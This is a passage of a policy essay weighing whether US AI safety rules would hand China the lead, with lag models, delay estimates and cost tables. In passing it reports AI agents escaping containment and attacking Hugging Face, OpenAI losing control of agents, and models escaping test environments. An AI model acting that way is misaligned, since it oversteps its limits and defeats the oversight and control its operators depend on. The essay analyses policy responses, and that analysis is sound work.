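If Chinese developers depend entirely on American advances, they keep progressing after the Americans stop, because they still have six months of American work left to copy. They gradually slow down as less of it remains. When the Americans resume, the Chinese developers have little left to copy, so the American lead grows back to about six months.

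If they are partly dependent, say with half their progress coming from their own research and half from copying, the result lies in between. During the halt, the lead in months after t months is:

lead = (6 + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The variable a is the speed of China's own research as a share of the usual American speed, and δ, as before, is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. The US lead holds steady at six months if a + 6δ = 1, so δ is 1/12 if half of Chinese progress comes from copying and 1/6 if all of it does.

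| Chinese developers | Lead when the halt ends | Lead a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Half dependent | 3.3 months | 5.0 months |
| Fully dependent | 3.6 months | 5.7 months |

China's reliance on US advances does little to protect the US lead during a halt, but it lets the lead recover afterwards. Over several years, a loss that would be permanent against an independent rival becomes mostly temporary.

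Parrack estimates that a Chinese lab's own research would run at 53 percent of American speed, which is close to the case where half of China's progress depends on US advances. In Gan's main scenario, 81 percent of Chinese progress comes from copying, and the US lead would be 3.5 months at the end of the halt and 5.5 months a year later.

A delay to release has a different effect, because developers can't train on a model's outputs until they have access to the model. If a test holds back an American release for 30 days while American research continues, Chinese developers who rely on those outputs also get them 30 days late. The American lead, counting unreleased models, could then grow by up to 30 days. Lost revenue would offset some of this gain. By the earlier estimate, three such delays a year would set an American developer back roughly 7 to 13 days. Whether the lead grows or shrinks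 overall depends on how much Chinese developers need the outputs.

### China's rules for public AI services

In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that China has over half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks they have been the most burdensome in the world over the past four years. The first, from 2021 onwards, governed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

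The most important regulation dates from 2023 and covers generative AI that the public uses. Developers must register their models with the government and test them before release. In one test, the model answers thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, ranging from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be correct by the government's standards. Developers must also screen their training data in a similar way.

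At first this slowed the release of Chinese models considerably. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Sheehan reports that enforcement has become far more streamlined as officials have gained experience with the technology, but he doesn't say how long approval takes now.

Even a wait of several months for approval may not have slowed Chinese research much. The approval requirement applies to models offered to the public, so a company could keep using a model internally while it waited, as an American company could during a 30-day government test. Chinese companies must also screen training data, which happens earlier in development and could delay a training run, although staff can screen new data while other work continues.

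The 2023 tests also mostly cover content. They check whether a model complies with censorship rules, so a model could pass them while being very good at hacking. Over the past two years, the government has added rules on labelling AI-generated material, psychological harm to users and job losses. Many Americans would recognise the purposes of these rules, but they barely address whether developers can control their most capable models.

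China enforced its AI rules more actively in 2026. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Such penalties fall on consumer products and have little effect on how fast a laboratory trains its next model.

### Newer rules closer to research

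Chinese officials have taken an interest in loss of control since at least 2024. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) recounts that a government safety framework warned that year of AI that might act on its own and compete with humans for control, and that a 2025 version expanded on the warning. The third version came out in September 2026. Mills reports that it extends to AI agents and open-source models. The latter matter because most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

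Chinese officials are also building a benchmark that tests models for data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026). These are ordinary product faults rather than frontier dangers.

The plans that officials described in November go further. They include safety standards that apply from development through deployment, and legislation covering data, computing power and algorithms, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports AiSeek draws on link the standards to the fear that AI could escape human control, but they give no timetable. The standards are still only planned. If they made developers wait before training or internal use, they would be the first Chinese AI rules to slow frontier research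 substantially.

China could also act against a dangerous model without new legislation. Its government already approves models before release and could add tests of hacking ability to that procedure, as the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests. The United States had to create such a procedure in a hurry in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos appeared.

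### Whether the rules slowed Chinese companies

When the generative AI regulation took effect in mid-2023, China's best models were far behind the American ones. Over the next two years, Chinese companies largely caught up. Sheehan doesn't credit the regulation with this. He thinks that capital, research talent and computing power matter much more than policy, and that Chinese officials limited the damage by issuing narrow rules quickly and revising them as they learned. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) likewise argue that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do.

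China's record is good evidence that a country can make companies wait months before releasing models and still gain on its rival. It doesn't show how fast Chinese companies would have advanced without the rules, and the companies that left generative AI may have been a real loss. It is also weak evidence about rules that restrict research, because China has had no significant ones. An American official could cite it to defend a 30-day test before release, but not to defend a cap on research compute.

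Chinese companies may also have had time to comply with the rules because they were catching up. A company that copies methods others have already tested wastes less time on failed experiments, so it has more time for paperwork than the leader, which has no one to copy.

### The fast-follower claim

A fast follower stays close behind the leader by copying and adapting the leader's advances. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes this as China's strategy. China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Until then, it would accept weaker models, use smuggled chips and stolen advances to stay one or two years behind the US instead of four or five, and try to win on adoption.

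By these figures, smuggling and copying together put China two to four years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That would make China heavily dependent on the US, but Alexander based his view mostly on private conversations, and the measured US lead in mid-2026 was well under a year. Smuggled chips also shouldn't count as dependence on the pace of American research, because a rule that slows American developers doesn't reduce the number of chips reaching China.

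There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the Chinese government cares more about using AI than about reaching superhuman AI first. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and that they especially emphasize robotics. Planned spending also supports the claim. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026 alone.

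Rohit Krishnan, writing in Strange Loop Canon, doubts that the strategy will last. He points out that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, an exception that Alexander also notes. Krishnan adds that the Chinese government has often moved huge amounts of capital once it saw a strategic opportunity. The strategy depends on officials not believing in superhuman AI, so it could change within months if they changed their minds after seeing a new American model.

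He also says China already leads in electric cars, solar panels, 5G networks, financial technology, probably quantum communications, much defence technology and, it seems, humanoid robots. These examples show that a country can start as a follower and end up ahead. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI models, because many are manufacturing industries in which China had ample factories and suppliers, whereas its AI developers are short of advanced chips, their most important input.

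### How much China takes from American work

American advances reach China by several routes. Researchers everywhere read the same papers, engineers take methods with them when they change employers, and developers can distil American models by training their own models on the outputs. Chan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all documented large distillation campaigns, some of them run through networks of accounts that hid where the requests came from. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) describes China's reliance on American advances as freeriding.

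Chan nevertheless thinks that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, because it can improve a model only so far. Chinese laboratories have also published methods of their own. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others, that uses fewer computing resources, and Z.ai, another Chinese company, adopted it. Moonshot developed another variant that handles texts of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) with far fewer computing resources. China also needs foreign researchers less than most countries do because, according to Sheehan, it produces more top AI researchers than any other country.

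These inventions make full dependence on US advances very unlikely. But they mostly reduce the cost of running models, and making a known capability cheaper doesn't show that China can reach a new one first. The late-November report that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind also suggests that copying matters, though the effects of the two measures are hard to separate. Partial dependence fits the evidence best. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on US advances, so half is only a convenient guess.

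The more China's AI progress depends on copying American companies, the less able China is to overtake the United States if those companies slow down. Some opponents of regulation say both that China steals its progress from these companies and that it would race ahead if they slowed down. Both can be true for a while, because China could keep copying existing American advances until none were left to copy.

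### The speedboat and the water skier

In September 2026 an analysis extended this reasoning to argue that stricter American rules would slow China as well. The news summary *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), which circulated on 27 September, doesn't name the analyst or the original publication, so readers can judge the argument only by its reasoning.

Sheehan observes that China relies on distilling American models because it has only about a tenth of America's computing power. The analyst infers that if the United States slows down, China must too. The analyst adds that China has regulated AI since 2021 and that its officials want more oversight, so the United States would not be alone in regulating. On this view, stricter American rules could both reduce the danger from cyberattacks and weapons and slow China's access to new advances.

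The comparison fits the calculation for a fully dependent China, though perhaps not in the way the analyst intended. When a boat slows down, the skier glides towards it for a while, just as China would keep catching up with the US for a while after a US slowdown. But the comparison assumes complete dependence, which Chan's evidence contradicts. If China did half of its research itself, it would keep advancing after the US stopped and would eventually overtake it.

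Chinese technology analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that American actions would not constrain China's progress, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026). He has an incentive to say so and offers no measurements. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, who is at Stanford, calls the belief that China would not slow down if the United States did one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. Both views are predictions about a situation that hasn't occurred.

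### Could safety rules lengthen the lead?

Alexander argues that cheap safety rules would change the United States' position relative to China so little that it is unclear whether they would hurt or help it. He gives four reasons.

Safety rules can also improve security, since measures that keep a model from escaping can keep spies out. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but it lets each company choose its own precautions, so the improvement may be small. Krishnan argues that developers already guard weights worth billions of dollars. He adds that better security helps only if China advances through theft, and he doubts that it does.

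The security benefit of a rule wouldn't have to be large to make up for a short delay. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, or 182 days. A rule that delays progress by three to six days, as in Alexander's 2 percent case, would break even if it lowered the chance of such a theft by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The SB 53 paperwork, which causes a delay of 7 to 15 minutes, would break even with a reduction of less than a hundredth of a point. Lifland expects a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research to delay progress by about two months. That rule would have to lower the chance of theft by about 33 points, and a security benefit that large is unlikely.

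Alexander's second reason is that safety advocates want chips that report their location, which would make smuggling harder. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with it. By his conversion of computing power into time, a threefold difference in total computing power equals about six to 12 months. The projection covers only one year's new chips, so the effect would be smaller at first, but it would still far exceed a few days of testing. This is a strong argument for tracking chips, but it doesn't support a testing or liability law that leaves chips out.

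He also expects early, modest rules to prevent harsh ones after an accident. If an accident would lead to a six-month American halt, rules that add 1 percent to training costs but halve the chance of an accident would prevent at least as much delay, on average, as they cause, provided the original chance was at least 1.8 to 3.5 percent. After the events of 2026, that threshold doesn't seem high. It is less clear that such rules would halve the chance, since SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

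American caution might also strengthen the people in China who want caution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how fear of the other side's dominance leads governments to remove safeguards. A visible American safeguard could weaken that fear. This is the least certain of the four benefits, because it depends on how Chinese officials interpret American motives.

### What Chinese officials say

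Chinese leaders talk about the dangers of AI more readily than Trump does. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said at the September summit in Washington that AI must develop under human control. Earlier in 2026, he had called for strong regulation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 23 September, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a global governance framework based on consensus. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic's researchers also drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

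Chinese officials and experts are much less receptive to an American slowdown designed to keep China behind. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition. Two days later, experts said in the Global Times that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). State media have an interest in that interpretation, but it isn't unreasonable, since Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside the slowdown. Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they think the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

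American restraint is therefore more likely to encourage Chinese restraint if the US doesn't present it as a way to stay ahead. This is awkward for American politicians, because they rely on a promise to stay ahead to make restraint acceptable at home.

### The incident channel

After their three-day summit, the US and Chinese governments announced on 25 and 26 September that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold their next talks on the risks and benefits of AI by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two statements, except that the American one uses "SI", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

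The channel doesn't limit what either country may build, so it slows neither of them down. It would mainly be useful in an emergency. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

American officials could give that explanation only if they knew about the escape. They might not, because OpenAI itself discovered the Hugging Face attack late and, in California's view, SB 53 didn't require a report. Faster monitoring inside companies and a broader duty to report incidents would make the channel far more useful, and would slow AI progress only slightly as long as a report doesn't trigger a halt.

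## Does the China argument treat cheap measures as costly ones?

A duty to report incidents and a six-month halt would affect the American lead very differently, but opponents of regulation often use the China argument against both. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The measure slows American developers.
2. The delay is large compared with the American lead.
3. The measure doesn't slow Chinese developers by about as much.
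4. Losing that much of the lead would do more harm than the measure prevents.

If all four are true, the United States should reject the measure. They combine into a single comparison, in which the argument succeeds if:

(D − C) / L × H > p × K

D is the delay to American developers, C is the delay to Chinese developers and L is the American lead, all in days. H is the harm from losing the whole lead, K is the harm from an AI catastrophe, and p is how much the measure lowers the chance of that catastrophe. The comparison assumes that every day of the lead is worth the same.

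Nobody can measure H or K, but only their ratio matters. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026). People who have that kind of catastrophe in mind would presumably rate it at least ten times as bad as falling behind China, so the table uses a ratio of ten. It also uses a lead of four months, the low end of the range for mid-2026, which favours the China argument.

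| Measure | Delay to US research | Share of the lead | Does China keep its pace? | Cut in the chance of catastrophe needed to justify the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reports: paperwork only | Up to 15 minutes a year | Under 0.01% | Yes | Under 0.001 points |
| The same, with testing and outside audits | 3 to 6 days | 2 to 5% | Yes | 0.2 to 0.5 points |
| Government test alongside the company's own, before release | None | None | Yes | Any |
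| Test of every model before internal use | 3 to 6 weeks a year | 17 to 34% | Yes | 1.7 to 3.4 points |
| Liability for a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of a $1 trillion accident | 6 to 12 days | 5 to 10% | Yes | 0.5 to 1 point |
| Research compute cut by half | 3.5 months a year | 88% | Mostly, with less to copy | About 9 points |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research | 2 to 5 months | 50 to 125% | Mostly, with less to copy | 5 to 12.5 points |
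| Six-month halt in the US only, by law or court order | Up to 6 months | Up to 150% | Mostly, with less to copy | Up to 15 points |
| Six-month halt in both countries | Up to 6 months | About none | No | Almost any |

Anyone who thinks that losing the lead would be just as bad as the catastrophe should multiply the last column by ten.

The China argument fails against reporting duties and against tests that run alongside a company's own. It is weak against audits and ordinary damages, which would be worthwhile if they cut Hubinger's 10 percent risk by half a percentage point, a twentieth of it. It is much stronger against the compulsory wait, which would have to remove at least half of that risk. The argument doesn't apply to a halt that also covered China, because the lead would stay about where it was. Astral Codex Ten points out that even Pause AI, the most extreme of the groups that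 want a halt, mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

The figures for the measures that slow AI progress substantially may be too high, because they leave out any slowdown in China. *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026) reports that Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of the job site Indeed, also compares China to a water skier towed by the United States. *America First* makes the milder claim that coordinated pacing by American laboratories would probably also slow open models elsewhere, and describes this as speculation. If China's progress depends even partly on American progress, the United States would regain much of any lead it lost.

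### What opponents have used it against

The argument is older than AI safety laws. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have demanded more of developers than SB 53 does, including tests before release, but even several weeks of extra testing would not have used up a lead that then averaged seven months. (Transformer's main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks, so the outlet has a side in this dispute.)

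In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, used the argument against a much lighter requirement. President Biden's AI order mainly required frontier developers to share test results with the government. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies", and cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that the race was close. But a close race is not evidence that sharing test results causes a delay.

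OpenAI made a more careful case in a submission to the White House on 13 March 2025. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wanted federal protection from state rules on the security of frontier models and gave SB 1047 as an example, although Governor Newsom had already vetoed it. Lehane is right about enforcement, which supports the premise that China keeps its pace. He did not estimate the delay, and wrote only that state laws "could" impose burdensome requirements. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, so the company no longer seems to think that every state safety law helps China.

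When Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes the China argument, he usually has more burdensome rules in mind. Announcing a hearing in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports that he said afterwards that all four witnesses, including Sam Altman, had agreed that a heavy-handed European approach would be disastrous. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* shows that he mainly objects to prior approval by the government. The China argument has some force against a slow approval system.

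Cruz then extends the argument to lighter measures. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he criticises licensing and a new regulatory agency, then calls guardrails "pseudo-regulations disguised as safety measures". Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* reports that he also supports a moratorium on state AI laws and named California's and Colorado's as threats to innovation. Colorado's original law could have slowed frontier research only indirectly.

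In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulations, regardless of their cost. It never became law. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the leader of a technology trade group who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said that a state-by-state system would slow the country down. Advertisements for the moratorium warned against letting China get the upper hand. That year the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, also cited China in arguing against a patchwork of state laws. The objection to a patchwork supports a single national standard, but the moratorium would have removed the state rules without setting a national standard.

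The September 2026 uses of the China argument are different because they mostly answered calls for a slowdown, which would slow American developers. On 14 September, President Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). Chinese state media called the same slowdown proposal an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*), so they and Trump can't both be right about which country it would help.

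Trump also denied the danger. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he called the fears "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. If a measure prevents no harm, even a delay of minutes is too much, so for Trump the disagreement is more about the risk than about China. But his actions suggest he takes some of the risk seriously. In the same post he boasted of the government's "tremendous" regulatory power over AI companies, and two weeks later he endorsed outside audits for all the leading American developers.

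In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (published on the British site UnHerd, 16 September), Elliot Leavy (2026) objects to Amodei's whole plan, including the slowdown, evaluators inside companies and tests before release. The China argument applies to the slowdown, but much less to the evaluators, who take up little of a company's time. Amodei made this criticism easier by presenting measures that slow companies a lot and measures that barely slow them as one plan.

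Leavy has a better point about open-weight models. Developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a law that required them to be able to do so could end American open-weight releases. Users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, so the loss of American influence abroad is a drawback of some testing laws, even if the best American models keep their lead. Legislators could limit this loss by exempting open-weight models well below the frontier.

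Some politicians' positions leave more room for measures that barely slow AI progress than their slogans suggest. On 26 September, Representative Jodey Arrington of Texas argued for erring on the side of innovation and said, "Zero risk means we lose." Foxhall and Dey report that he also endorsed managing the risk responsibly, and a reporting duty is compatible with all of these remarks.

The China argument often treats measures that would slow AI progress only slightly as if they would slow it a lot. Sacks's attack on Biden's order and the campaign for the moratorium are the clearest cases. Trump and Leavy, however, were responding to a proposal that really would slow progress, and the dispute with them is about whether the slowdown would be worth it.

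### Critics of the argument

In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, sorts rules by the harm they prevent. He observes that nobody says the United States should have waited for China before limiting air pollution from power plants. Americans breathe the air, so they benefit from the limits whatever China does. Climate change is harder because emissions anywhere warm the whole planet, but he thinks American cuts still help Americans and may encourage other countries to act.

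Sunstein argues that much AI regulation resembles the air pollution case. American courts already hold AI companies liable for fraud or trespass without asking whether Chinese courts do the same. He would support an AI commission that built on such laws, for example to protect property and computer security. The attack on Hugging Face fits his argument because better containment at OpenAI would have prevented it even if every Chinese laboratory had stayed careless.

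The argument is less complete for catastrophes that could start in either country. An American rule can't stop a Chinese model from attacking American computers, so it removes only the American share of the risk. That share may well be larger while American models are the most capable, but a costly rule could shrink it by letting China take the lead. Sunstein allows for this by requiring that his commission neither stifle desirable innovation nor endanger American interests. His example is a rule against AI cyberattacks that also holds back AI defences. For costly measures, his test therefore still requires comparing the loss of lead with the harm prevented.

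*Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines the assumptions behind what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", which are that a lead lasts, that safety rules cause serious delay, and that getting ahead without them makes a country safer. He challenges the first by citing a fall in the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This evidence weakens the claim that losing the lead would be a disaster, because a short-lived lead is worth less. But it also supports the China argument in another respect, because any given delay uses up a larger share of a shorter lead.

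Abiri argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. These examples show that staff, deadlines and clear requirements can greatly shorten a review, which matters for any law that makes AI developers wait. But because both compare a slow regulator with a faster one, they don't show that companies move faster with regulation than without it.

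Abiri's environmental evidence is also hard to apply to AI. California's car-emissions rules encouraged companies to develop electric cars because the rules required them. A safety law might similarly encourage better containment or monitoring without making the next model arrive sooner. He concedes that bad rules cause real delay. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

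Law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race. The race to the Moon ended when astronauts landed, but military and economic competition in AI has no such endpoint. Knowledge also spreads to competitors. OpenAI explained little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have been hard to copy for decades. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the factories and manufacturing know-how they require, which are much harder to copy than a research idea.

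They accept that an American lead is worth having, but object that politicians treat it as an absolute requirement. Governments weigh leadership in drugs or cars against the harm of leaving those industries unregulated. If they treated AI the same way, the China argument would become an ordinary weighing of benefits against drawbacks, and reporting duties would be easy to justify.

The main exception they discuss is recursive self-improvement, which might let a small lead grow until nobody could catch up. They doubt this would happen, because returns usually diminish and because chips and electricity would limit the pace. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly thanks to AI, makes the exception harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that a lead would become permanent, since Chinese developers could start the same process some months later.

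Amodei offers the fullest defence of the premise that losing the lead would do great harm. Bauschard quotes him warning that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that a successful project could give China military dominance. If the first claim is right, losing the lead could cause a catastrophe as well as a political defeat, but the claim is less convincing now that American companies' own models have begun escaping from test environments. Bauschard adds that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, but assumes when he writes about China that AI would obey the state that built it. Bauschard also cites a warning that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought an American company was close to a decisive advantage. If that is right, a longer American lead is also dangerous.

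### The best defence of the argument

Opponents can accept that SB 53 costs almost nothing and still object to it. Rohit Krishnan argues that rules ratchet upwards, so a mild first law should count as the start of something larger. Recent events partly support him. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California published recommendations that include emergency shutdowns and a cap on recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

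But rules have also become weaker. SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, New York cut the fines in its RAISE Act, Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one, and Trump rescinded Biden's order. The Senate draft would add federal powers but also override state laws. A House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override them for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

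The ratchet can be counted as expected delay. If a reporting law made a later rule five percentage points more likely, and that rule would cause a two-month delay, the law would add three days to the expected delay. That is far more than the delay from the paperwork, but only 2.5 percent of a four-month lead. The law might also lower the chance of harsh rules by preventing an accident. And governments can take harsh measures without passing a mild law first. Garekar notes that the administration used export controls against Anthropic's models in June because no AI-specific safety law existed.

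Another defence is that many small costs add up. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills by March 2025. If all had passed, and each had cost a frontier developer as much as the highest estimate for SB 53's paperwork, the total delay would have been about eight days. Most of those bills had little to do with frontier development, and many were never likely to pass. The worry is much more serious for rules that take up researchers' time. Forty rules that each delayed a developer by three days would use up a four-month lead. Legislators should therefore add up the delays from all the rules that bind a developer, and a single national law would make that easier.

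Opponents can also reject the assumption that every day of the lead is worth the same. If everything depends on who first reaches some decisive capability, a delay does no harm unless it changes the winner, in which case it does enormous harm. The chance of this can be estimated roughly. Suppose that the United States expects to be m months ahead at the decisive moment, with a standard deviation of s months. A short delay of d months changes the winner with a probability of about:

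(d / s) × φ(m / s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With an expected lead of six months and a standard deviation of three months, a one-week delay changes the winner about 0.4 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent if the two countries were level. Each week matters more in a close race, and a 3 percent chance of losing one is serious. Fifteen minutes of paperwork would change the winner in about one of every 22,000 level races. A close race also makes setbacks from accidents and theft more dangerous, which strengthens the case for rules that prevent them.

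The last defence of the China argument is that nobody knows how much a rule slows work inside a company. A one-in-ten chance that a law slows all research by 10 percent would add almost four days a year to the expected delay. For a reporting law, that possibility matters far more than the known burdens. Legislators could respond by not imposing duties on individual research decisions and by reviewing the law after a year or two, when companies will have records of how long compliance took.

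### Cheap measures may be too weak

Matt Reardon raises a harder problem for supporters of regulation in a comment on Sunstein's essay. He accepts that some worthwhile AI rules have nothing to do with foreign competition. But he thinks the current debate is about rules strong enough to make people feel very secure against existential risks, and that those rules directly affect the research on which the competition depends. If he is right, rules that slow research little enough to pass may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

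The events of 2026 support his view, since SB 53 didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face and a test before release would have come too late. Roll Call's headline on the House draft quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Responding to the September calls for a slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders said a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes rather than ease off.

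SB 53's small effect on the pace of AI development is therefore no evidence that a catastrophe can be prevented with little delay. If preventing one takes years of slower development, as the AI Futures Project believes, then reporting laws leave most of the danger in place. A weak law can even do harm if legislators treat it as sufficient and stop working on stronger ones. Anyone who wants strong measures has to answer the strongest form of the China argument, either by showing that the risk is high enough to justify losing part of the lead or by bringing China into an agreement.

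This problem doesn't make the China argument valid against measures that barely slow AI progress, though. A law that delays a country's AI progress by 15 minutes is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. The law's weakness is a reason to add other measures, and opponents who call it useless can't also say that it would make the country lose the race.

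More safety also doesn't always mean more delay, because some strong measures cost money instead of time. In Gan's model of a single developer, for example, the developer can move chips from serving customers to safety research without delaying new capabilities. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run will probably cause little delay too, though it sounds drastic. These exceptions weaken the dilemma but don't remove it, because if the danger comes from the speed of research itself, only slower research will reduce it.

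### Whether cheap measures can improve costly ones

A reporting law that prevents nothing directly may still help officials judge when a measure that shortens the country's lead is necessary. Suppose a rule would shorten the lead by 60 days. It would prevent harm as bad as losing 200 days if a new kind of model is dangerous, and nothing if the model is harmless. Officials think there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. The expected benefit is therefore 40 days, less than the 60 days lost, so without further information they should reject the rule.

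If reliable reports told them which case they were in, they could impose the rule only when it was needed, with an average gain of:

0.2 × (200 − 60) = 28 days

Real reports would be less reliable. If they revealed half of the dangerous cases and raised a false alarm in 10 percent of the harmless ones, the average gain would be:

0.2 × 0.5 × 140 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 60 ≈ 9 days

This is more than reporting, testing and audits together seem likely to cost. But if the reports revealed fewer than about one in six dangerous cases, the information would be worth nothing, because officials would do better to ignore it.

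Better information can also benefit opponents of a slowdown. If officials initially put the danger at 40 percent, they would impose the rule without waiting for evidence. Perfect information would then prevent an average of 36 days of unnecessary delay.

Experience so far suggests that companies have the right information but reporting laws don't yet get them to disclose it. California learned from an investigation, not from a report under SB 53, how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and Anthropic kept much of METR's best evidence out of the published assessment. A wider definition of a reportable incident would help get cases like OpenAI's reported, and companies could send sensitive findings like METR's to officials without publishing them.

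Some measures that slow AI progress a lot can't work without one that slows it very little. Caps on research compute depend on disclosure, for example, and some pauses depend on test results. Officials need time to build systems for disclosure and testing and to learn how far to trust them. If they start only after an accident, they will have to choose quickly between doing nothing and using a blunt measure such as the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

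With both better information and the ratchet, a report leads to a stronger rule. Opponents fear that officials would impose such rules when the danger was slight. In the example, the reports lose their value once about 29 percent of harmless cases set off false alarms. Requiring a court order would limit false alarms, but it would also slow officials when the danger was real.
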